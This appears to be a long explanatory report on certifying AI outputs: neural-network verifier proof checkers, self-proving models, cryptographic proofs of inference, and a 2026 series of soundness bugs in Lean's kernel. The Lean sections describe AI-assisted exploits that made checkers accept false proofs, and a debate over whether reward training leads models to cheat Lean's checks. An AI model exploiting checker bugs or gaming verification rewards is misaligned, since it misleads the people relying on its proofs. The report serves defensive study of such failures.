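Verifying Marabou itself would be nearly infeasible because it is so large and complex. Komendantskaya (2025, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*) writes that checking its proofs is a good substitute if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. The 2022 checker met the first condition because it mostly had to walk through a tree, multiply and add. It did not meet the second, because its developers wrote it in C++ without proving it correct, and it used floating-point arithmetic.

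Rounding is a problem for a checker because the test at each leaf is whether a number is negative. Consider the inequalities u + v − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 0.3, −u ≤ −0.1 and −v ≤ −0.2. They add up to 0 ≤ 0, and u = 0.1, v = 0.2 and x = 0.3 satisfy all four. But in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the right-hand side of the sum, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2, comes out as about −2.8 × 10^−17. A checker that only tested whether this result was negative would wrongly conclude that the inequalities contradict each other.

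Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore wrote a new checker, Imarabou, in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover and can calculate exactly. They proved three things about it:

- if the checker accepts the multipliers at a leaf, the constraints there have no solution;
- the two cases of a split cover every possibility;
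- each of the eight lemma rules is valid.

They left for later the theorem that would combine these results and show that the network has no counterexample whenever the program accepts a whole tree. Desmartin and colleagues describe their checker, Imarabou, as having a "certified core", which is more accurate than Komendantskaya's description of it as the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification.

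On 90 questions about a network that steers a small robot, both checkers accepted every proof, but the new one, Imarabou, took about 106 seconds on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ version, which took about 0.05 seconds. Exact arithmetic is one reason, but Desmartin and colleagues think that much of the difference comes from their data structures, which they chose to make the checker easier to prove correct.

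Unlike Keel, the eBPF checker, Imarabou needs no separate C version, because Imandra runs the same code that the proofs describe.

### Certificates made of fractions

A verifier can search with fast floating-point arithmetic as long as the certificate it produces is exact. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes certificates that contain only whole numbers and fractions, and a checker that tests the three conditions on λ exactly. A second kind of certificate proves lemmas, and its multipliers must combine known inequalities into the lemma's inequality instead of into a contradiction.

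Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf whose constraints have d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities the verifier has generated. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that the checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Both results apply to a single leaf, so a proof with millions of leaves is still large.

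The work is theoretical, with small examples worked by hand and no experiments. One practical difficulty is converting a solver's rounded multipliers into fractions. If a multiplier should be 1/3 and the solver returns 0.3333, the variables no longer cancel exactly, and the checker rejects a certificate that was nearly right. Marabou's format tolerates rounding better. It stores multipliers only for the network's equations, and the checker works out the largest value the weighted sum of these equations can take within the variables' limits. The equations require this sum to be zero, so a negative maximum is a contradiction even if some variables haven't cancelled.

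### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Photo classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

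Organisers include questions that tools may fail to answer, so these are the sizes researchers attempt. The last row therefore doesn't mean that anyone can verify VGGNet16 in general. The difficulty also depends on how much the input may vary and how the network was trained.

Results for the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, are a better guide to what works. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran it on image classifiers trained for robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and it answered 95% of 60,000 questions. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 57.2% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.5% against changes of up to 8 brightness levels, compared with the 32% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018. It ran out of time on 1.3% of the images, so at least a fifth of all the images were labelled correctly but had no certificate because a small change really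 could alter the label. On a wider network trained for changes of 2 levels, it timed out on 14% of the questions.

Proof production has been tested on much smaller networks. The ACAS Xu networks in the 2022 experiment have about a ten-thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16.

### The network that actually runs

A proof from Marabou applies to a mathematical description of the network, and the deployed program may behave slightly differently. Verifiers read networks in a standard file format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues report that converting a network to ONNX is still largely manual and that nobody verifies the result. The format also lacks a formal definition, and its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence.

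ONNX does not specify the order of additions either, and that order can change the result, as the example with 100,000,000 showed. Graphics cards do many additions in parallel, and software libraries use whichever algorithm is fastest on the machine or merge several layers into one. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two computers, so the competition's organisers test every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. That makes their decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could get a different verdict on another system.

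PyRAT, which came third in 2026, narrows the gap by accounting for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Networks that calculate with integers avoid some rounding problems, but they need different verification methods. General software verifiers could also check the deployed code directly, but they struggle with its size and complexity.

Another gap lies in the software that turns real objects into numbers before they reach the network. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, their makers took a sentence, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model, and a rewording that the makers did not generate may fall outside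 the box.

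## Models that prove each answer they give

Proofs about a whole network cover every input in some region at once, and they are not yet feasible for networks the size of a language model. Someone with a single question needs only evidence that this one answer is right. Average accuracy doesn't provide it. If a model gets 99% of algebra questions right, its user still can't tell whether a particular answer is among the 1% it gets wrong.

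People design certifying algorithms, such as the two-colouring program, to return evidence with every answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to return such evidence, and they call the result a *self-proving model*.

### A certificate for a greatest common divisor

Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Suppose a model receives 212 and 159 and answers 53. Its certificate is the pair of numbers 1 and −1, and the checker does two things:

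1. It confirms that 53 divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. It multiplies the two inputs by the numbers in the certificate and adds the results: 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first line shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53.

A wrong answer fails at least one of the two lines. If the model answers 106, the first line fails because 106 does not divide 159. If it answers 1, the first line passes, but no certificate can satisfy the second, because adding multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. Bézout's theorem guarantees a suitable pair of numbers for every right answer, so the method is complete as well as sound.

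### Being right and being able to prove it

This certificate is a single message. Amit and colleagues' definition also allows an *interactive proof*, in which the checker sends the model a series of questions before deciding.

A textbook example is the claim that two graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its vertex names and asks the model which graph was picked. A powerful enough model can always answer correctly if the graphs differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, in which case its probability of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. This probability is the *soundness error*. It applies only if the model has no access to the checker's choices in advance, so a log of the conversation is poor evidence for a third party who suspects that it did.

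Amit and colleagues measure two things about a model, both for inputs drawn at random from some fixed distribution:

- its *correctness*, the probability that its answer is right;
- its *verifiability*, the probability that the checker accepts its answer and proof.

If the soundness error is s, a model's correctness is at least its verifiability minus s. Correctness does not give a similar lower bound on verifiability, because a model can give right answers without being able to prove any of them.

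Verifiability is an average over inputs, but soundness holds for every input and every model, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows the checker's code. If users ask questions unlike those in the training data, the model may fail more often to prove its answers, but the checker will still reject the wrong ones.

In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. To use them in practice, someone has to define the right answer formally and write a checker that does less work than solving the problem. Both are available for AI systems that write mathematical proofs in Lean, which Amit and colleagues count as special cases of their definition.

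### Training a model to prove its answers

The first training method, *Transcript Learning*, teaches the model to imitate proofs that the checker accepts. If an ordinary program can solve the problem efficiently, it can generate these proofs. Otherwise, one can sometimes start from a proof and construct a matching question, though the model may then learn quirks of how the questions were constructed.

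The second method, *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, needs no examples. The model writes an answer y and a proof π, and the training program makes them more likely if the checker accepts them. For a proof of one message, Amit and colleagues' result says that

∇ver(θ) = E[A · ∇ log p(y, π)].

Here θ is the model's parameters, ver(θ) is its verifiability, p(y, π) is the probability that it writes this answer and proof, and A is 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if not. ∇ is the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest, and E is the average over many attempts. Each update therefore raises verifiability on average, and the formula uses nothing about the checker except its decision. But a model that never produces an acceptable proof learns nothing, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

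Amit and colleagues say researchers have since widely adopted this method under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training is similar, but much of the later work rewards a model for matching a stored solution, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

They also tried adding intermediate steps to the training examples. The numbers in a certificate can be hard to guess. For 240 and 46, whose greatest common divisor is 2, the usual method (Euclid's algorithm) works towards them like this:

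| Remainder | As a combination of 240 and 46 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 240 − 5 × 46 |
| 6 | −4 × 240 + 21 × 46 |
| 4 | 5 × 240 − 26 × 46 |
| 2 | −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 |

Only the last line goes to the checker. In the experiment, the model saw the first few lines during training and could write such lines before giving its proof.

### What the experiment found

The networks were tiny, with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested verifiability on 1,000 new pairs:

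| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The network trained only on answers was right most often, but a user can't tell which few of its answers are wrong. The last network made more mistakes, and the checker would catch all of them, but the checker also rejects some right answers. With plain Transcript Learning, about 97% of the rejected answers were right, so a rejection was very weak evidence of a mistake. With intermediate steps, about two thirds of them were right. In either case, the user can ask again or find the answer some other way.

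Reinforcement learning took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. How much it helped is unclear, because the paper gives the starting verifiability as 60%, 48% and 40% in different places. The intermediate steps clearly helped, and the networks did more than copy them. They proved answers for so many pairs that some must have needed more steps than the training examples showed.

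A computer can find a greatest common divisor almost as easily as it can check one, so nobody needs this model. But the experiment shows that a network can learn to write certificates, at least for one simple task. Each new task would need its own checker and, with current methods, its own model.

### Does complexity put safe answers out of reach?

A certificate for each answer still needs a checker with fixed rules. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed set of rules can certify every safe case, and that AI systems should therefore attach a proof to each output.

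The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes each case as a string x that contains the input, the system's output and the policy that the output must obey. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system, there is some size of n beyond which the system cannot prove any statement of the form

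P(x) ∧ K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose a million-bit program goes through all the system's proofs, looks for a statement of this form with n equal to two million, and prints the x in the first one it finds. If it found such a statement, it would print x, so the complexity of x would be at most a million bits. But the system would have proved that the complexity of x is more than two million bits. A sound system therefore proves no such statement.

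Hasan concludes that no fixed system can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem is right, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the second half of the statement, K(x) > n, cannot be proved even on its own when n is large. A user only needs a proof of the first half, P(x). Two random million-digit numbers have very high complexity, yet the same two lines of arithmetic certify their greatest common divisor. Compliance with any policy that a program can test, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car, can also be certified regardless of complexity, because a record of the test is a proof.

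Any given formal system has true claims that it cannot prove, but high complexity is not the reason. The ZF axioms cannot prove whether a particular 230-state Turing machine halts, yet the machine can be fully described in fewer than 5,000 bits.

Even if the conclusion were true, it would weaken the case for Hasan's remedy. Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof that a checker accepts under the rules of one fixed system. If that system can't prove P(x), there is no valid proof to attach to the output. One could add axioms for the difficult case, but the user would then have to trust them. A better reason to certify single outputs is that a program can often test them directly.

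### Proofs of which model ran

Nobody can write a checker for most of what people ask language models to do, because there is no formal definition of a fair summary or good advice. A cryptographic *proof of inference* instead certifies that a particular model produced the output. The usual reason for wanting such a proof, given by Qu, Sun and colleagues in *zkGPT*, is that a provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

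The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. For each request, it runs the model, expresses the run as a very large set of equations and proves that the equations have a solution. The user checks this proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the user learns nothing else about the weights.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than running the model. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and a random test can check a product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether AB = C, pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the results almost always differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proofs of inference use more elaborate tests of this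 kind, which the checker can run without the weights. They also replace the checker's secret random numbers with numbers computed from the proof so far, which the producer cannot predict, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

The two kinds of certificate give different results for the question about 212 and 159:

| What the provider does | Certificate for the divisor | Proof of inference |
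|---|---|---|
| Runs the promised model, which answers 53 | valid | valid |
| Runs the promised model, which answers 1 | impossible | valid |
| Runs only a cheaper model, which answers 53 | valid | practically impossible |

In the last case, the provider could still run the promised model afterwards and prove that run if it also gives 53. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this would save no computing, because it takes at least as much as running the promised model in the first place.

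Similarly, a provider can prove that its model achieved a certain test score, but *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that the choice of test data or metrics can still make the score misleading.

### The price of a proof in 2026

A proof of inference needs an exact definition of the model, and floating-point results can change with the order of the additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

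Sable also calculates with remainders after division by a prime just below 2^31, so large numbers wrap around, as they did in the unsound product rule in BCF's checker. An equation could then hold between the remainders but not between the actual numbers, and a dishonest provider could exploit this. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on how large the numbers can get at every step.

The table compares four systems. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The others come from Solberg, though the time for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, is calculated from its reported speed.

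| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | 22 seconds for one run |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | about 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |

Maverick has 401 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token, which is close to the 13 billion in a model that zkLLM could already handle in 2024. Speed has improved more than model size. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

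Proving an answer still takes far longer than computing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to process it, and proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times for other systems.

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices among likely tokens. But it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely next one.

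Song wants providers to keep their ordinary floating-point models and prove only a random sample of the computation, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds.

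FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. They tested the C++ and CUDA programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct, so a user still has to trust that the checking program follows the protocol. The Keel team also proved in Lean that their C checker follows its protocol.

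## Bugs in Lean's proof checker in 2026

The teams behind Keel and FlashProve rely on Lean to check the proofs about their own programs. Most people who receive a mathematical proof from an AI also rely on Lean to check it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so confidence in such a proof depends on the program that checks it. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed nine flaws that could have caused Lean to accept a false theorem.

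### Building a proof and checking it

People and AI models usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, commands such as "use induction on n" or "finish this by arithmetic". Each tactic is a program that searches for the missing steps. Lean's *elaborator* runs the tactics and turns the result into a proof term, a single expression with every step spelled out. As in Necula and Lee's packet filters, the type of this expression is the statement it proves. The proof kernel computes the type and compares it with the theorem.

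Users can write their own tactics and notation as *metaprograms*, Lean programs that run while Lean is building a proof. A metaprogram with a bug may produce a wrong proof term, but the kernel should reject that term, just as it should reject a faulty proof from an AI.

This works only if the kernel is sound and the user knows which statement reached it. A metaprogram can interfere with both, because it normally runs in the same process as the kernel and can do anything an ordinary program can. It could even change what the word "theorem" means in a source file. Lean's manual, in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the last:

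| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | an incomplete or wrong proof of this theorem |
| A list of the axioms used | gaps and extra axioms in anything the theorem depends on |
| A second run of the kernel on the stored files | theorems that a metaprogram added without a check |
| Comparator with an outside checker | deliberate attacks, and bugs in one of the checkers |

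### Comparator, nanoda and lean4lean

Comparator is a tool for checking proofs from untrusted producers. It works like this:

1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a "challenge" file, and lists the axioms that the proof may use.
2. Comparator builds the producer's solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which its code should not be able to reach the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the statements and proof terms to a file that contains only data.
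4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the official kernel on that file, and an outside checker too if the user wants one.
5. It confirms that the theorem in the file is the one in the challenge.

Users still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator itself, Lean's logic and the statement in the challenge file, and hope that no bug affects all the checkers. Shortly before the release, Comparator's developer said that the design anticipated some attacks that were still theoretical, but that nobody else had stress-tested it yet (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

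The main outside checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust independently of the official kernel. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean and follows the official kernel much more closely. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official version, so it can have the same mistakes. Comparator requires neither checker, and nanoda is switched off in the sample configuration on Comparator's page at Reservoir, Lean's package index.

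### The first bug of the summer

In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in the official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets users define a value and hide it from later proofs, but the kernel did not check such values for undefined variables. Lean 4.32.1 fixed this on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Comparator users were not at risk.

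### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. The proof had no gaps and used no extra axioms, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

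The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how the kernel handles nested inductive types. A user defines an *inductive type* by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. A tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees, and this type is *nested* because trees occur inside another type, the list. The kernel handles a nested type like this by making a copy of the list definition for lists of trees and checking the copy together with the tree definition.

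The definition of a tree could instead replace the list with a type called Box, which takes two arguments, a label and the type of its contents, but whose members store only the contents. A parameter like this label, which appears in none of the stored fields, is a *phantom*. If the definition uses Box(x, Tree), the kernel's copy of Box has a field for the tree but does not contain x. The kernel checked only the copy, so x could be any expression, including one that breaks the typing rules. But x was still part of the accepted definition, and a later proof could use it to derive False, a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows.

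Lean's elaborator does check such arguments, so Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator with only the official kernel did not catch this, because the bad definition is still there after the export.

Unlike the official kernel, nanoda did check x, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that reads a component of a structured value includes the name of the value's structure, and nanoda did not check that this name was correct. The x in Kumar's proof exploited this. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had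 simply become available.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the repaired release to the same day. It also tells anyone handling possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda.

The bug later received an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-72844*), with a severity score of 6.8 out of 10. It is a security risk because people use Lean to verify software as well as mathematics, as Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*. A project that imports a malicious library could end up with a "proved" safety property that is false, much as a program can be compromised through one of its dependencies.

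### Whether to restrict metaprograms

Since the exploit used a metaprogram, one suggestion was to restrict metaprogramming or remove it from Lean. De Moura, who created Lean, called this misguided. The elaborator is untrusted by design, so the kernel must be sound even if the elaborator builds a bad term. An attacker also doesn't need a metaprogram. Lean stores finished theorems in files, and the attacker could write such a file directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own, in a separate process.

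This argument is convincing, and Necula and Lee applied the same reasoning to packet filters, where the attacker may change the code and the proof in any way. Someone could type Kumar's bad definition into Comparator's export file by hand, so restricting metaprograms would have made his trick less convenient without fixing the bug in the kernel.

### Two months of repairs

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura's postmortem of 1 August lists six resulting fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes three of the bugs as definite soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one. As far as anyone knows, the other two could not be used to prove something false. Only one of the six, a failure to recognise that certain types might be propositions, was a danger to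 people who used Comparator with the official kernel alone, and nanoda caught all six.

The search continued, and Lean 4.33.1 came out on 21 August, three days before de Moura published a second postmortem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two more bugs in the kernel's logic, both of which OpenAI's internal models exploited.

One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never wrongly returns "yes", but it sometimes returns "no" for equal expressions. It could therefore return "yes" for a and b, "yes" for b and c, and "no" for a and c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so after it had compared the first two pairs, its answer for a and c changed to "yes". That answer was correct, but the result now depended on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this to make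 the kernel generate a function whose type did not match what it computed. The agent then derived False in two ways, but nanoda rejected both proofs.

The other bug was more serious. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, since only the existence of a proof matters. The kernel must therefore prevent anyone from storing data in a proof and reading it out again. If one proof of P contained the value *true* and another contained *false*, the values read from them would have to be equal, so true would equal false. Before allowing such a read, the kernel tests whether the type in question is a proposition. When it couldn't simplify an expression far enough to decide, the test returned "no" instead of an error, and the kernel allowed the read.

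nanoda accepted the resulting proof of False as well, and it did so in its current version, as far as the release notes indicate. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. They also discovered that another file in the official kernel still contained a copy of the old test, which needed its own fix.

The bug was not new. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same test proofs, includes a false proof that combines it with the equality bug. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* shows that official kernels from version 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 accepted this proof. nanoda and lean4lean reject it, so this exploit must differ from the one that got through nanoda.

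Two more of the August repairs fixed bugs in memory management and arithmetic rather than in Lean's logic. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of how many places refer to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow, so that Lean reused memory that still held part of a proof. The portable Linux version of Lean contained an old copy of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, that gave wrong results in rare cases.

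In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug outside Lean's kernel. Lean has a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without a proof. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code disagreed with the definition in Lean's logic. Given a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This made an empty text equal to a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used the contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

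The editor showed its blue check marks next to that proof. But Lean adds an axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code, so the second check in the manual, listing the axioms, reveals that reliance. Comparator would also reject the proof if the user permitted only Lean's three standard axioms. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

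### How well the extra checks worked

The nine soundness bugs from July and August look like this:

| Fixed | Flaw | What stops a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | undefined variable in a hidden value | Comparator |
| 28 July | unchecked phantom argument (Collatz) | an up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | clash between internal names | Comparator or nanoda |
| 10 August | error in the module system | Comparator or nanoda |
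| 10 August | unrecognised proposition | nanoda |
| 21 August | equality depends on order | nanoda |
| 21 August | faulty test for propositions | probably lean4lean |
| 21 August | overflowing memory count | nanoda |
| 21 August | old arithmetic library | any checker that doesn't use it |

One interpretation is that a determined search will find bugs even in small checkers. Lean had very few known soundness bugs for years, and then people using strong AI models found nine in about two months. At least some of these bugs were already in older versions, so the good record before 2026 may mostly mean that nobody had looked this hard.

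Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the design of Lean's kernel, which has inductive types built in. Systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light derive them from a few axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't cause a contradiction. Paulson grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He also doubts the value of a second checker. On 30 July, he compared storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

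He seems to be right about inductive types. The Collatz bug and the name clash were both in the code for nested types, and at least one other exploit relied on a function that the kernel generates for an inductive type. But a simpler logic would not have prevented the overflowing memory count. His remark about independent checkers was out of date within two days, when de Moura reported a batch of bugs that nanoda had caught.

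The other reading is that the layered defences worked, because a false proof had to get past several of them and in most cases at least one stopped it. Even the Collatz proof needed two unrelated bugs and an old copy of nanoda. This reading seems closer to the truth, but the faulty test for propositions is an exception. Because of that bug, a user who ran Comparator with both the official kernel and nanoda, as the manual recommends, could still have accepted a false theorem. The bug got much less attention than the Collatz episode, although it is the better argument for using more than two checkers.

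These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs by people who were trying to prove something true. The exploits needed odd definitions that do not come up in ordinary work, and anyone can recheck an old proof with a repaired kernel. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, around 45% of them with Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He rejects both the view that soundness bugs and cheating AIs make Lean checks nearly worthless and the opposite view that Lean code settles the matter.

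### Exploits that nobody asked for

Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz proof, "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. But in December, Breitner (2026) reported in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. The Collatz proof seems to have been such a stunt, since Kumar used it to help launch a company that relies on a rival checker, Candle.

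The two statements are compatible, because a model that can exploit such bugs on request may not do so unasked. Breitner's observation also covers only what people have noticed. If a model exploits an unknown bug, its proof looks valid until someone fixes the bug and checks the proof again.

In September, Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, made a bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins $256 if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers discuss it but take at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. Max argues that AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Max also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their bugs on purpose or came across some while cheating in training.

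Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, expects more bugs and cheating but thinks the community would notice in time. To go unnoticed, an exploit has to look normal however people inspect it, and most don't. For example, Lean's elaborator immediately rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it back out as ordinary source code. The exported file also contains no code that can run, so experts can safely examine a suspicious proof for as long as they like.

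Thomas worries mainly about size, because a small exploit is much harder to find in a hundred million lines than in a hundred. Size is also a problem for the outside checkers. Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes four, two of them proved correct, and one command runs them all. But de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, concedes that the current way of exporting proofs to outside checkers does not scale to the largest projects, which include Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem and another project with more than 50 million lines.

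## Lean checkers that are themselves proved correct

The two checkers with correctness proofs are con-leche and con-ron. An independent checker like nanoda helps only if it doesn't share a bug with the official kernel, and one of the August bugs got past both. A proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem also covers bugs nobody has found yet. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, thinks it was always clear that such a checker was the real fix.

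### Verified and verifying checkers

A *verified* checker, such as Keel's checker for eBPF certificates, comes with a one-time proof that it never accepts a falsehood. A *verifying* checker has no such proof and instead justifies each step of each run in a simpler logic. A successful run shows the user that the theorem being checked holds, but little about how the checker will handle the next one.

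In the summer of 2026, a verified checker for Lean still seemed some way off. Mario Carneiro had been working on a correctness proof for lean4lean for years, and it did not yet cover inductive types. On 30 July, two days after the report of the Collatz bug, Breitner therefore asked Claude to build a verifying checker. The plan was to add a small proof system for set theory to nanoda and to interpret every Lean expression e as a set, written [e]. The checker would then prove a fact about sets at every step:

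- when it concludes that e has type t, it proves [e] ∈ [t];
- when it simplifies e to e′, or treats the two as equal, it proves [e] = [e′].

For example, Lean simplifies "the function x ↦ x + 1, applied to 2" to 2 + 1, and the checker would have to prove that both expressions stand for the same set.

After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it was too slow for practical use. This was partly because the set-theoretic version of a Lean expression can be very large, and the checker had to keep building and passing around statements about these expressions.

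The other cause was a missing inference. Replacing x with 2 is justified only if x ↦ x + 1 is a function and 2 is in its domain. An ordinary checker doesn't have to check this separately, because Lean's rules give "f applied to a" a type only if a fits f. But it doesn't follow from the fact that "f applied to a" belongs to some set, so this checker had to work out the types of both parts again before each such simplification to write its proof. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax". A verified checker at least avoids it, because its proof covers every run in advance.

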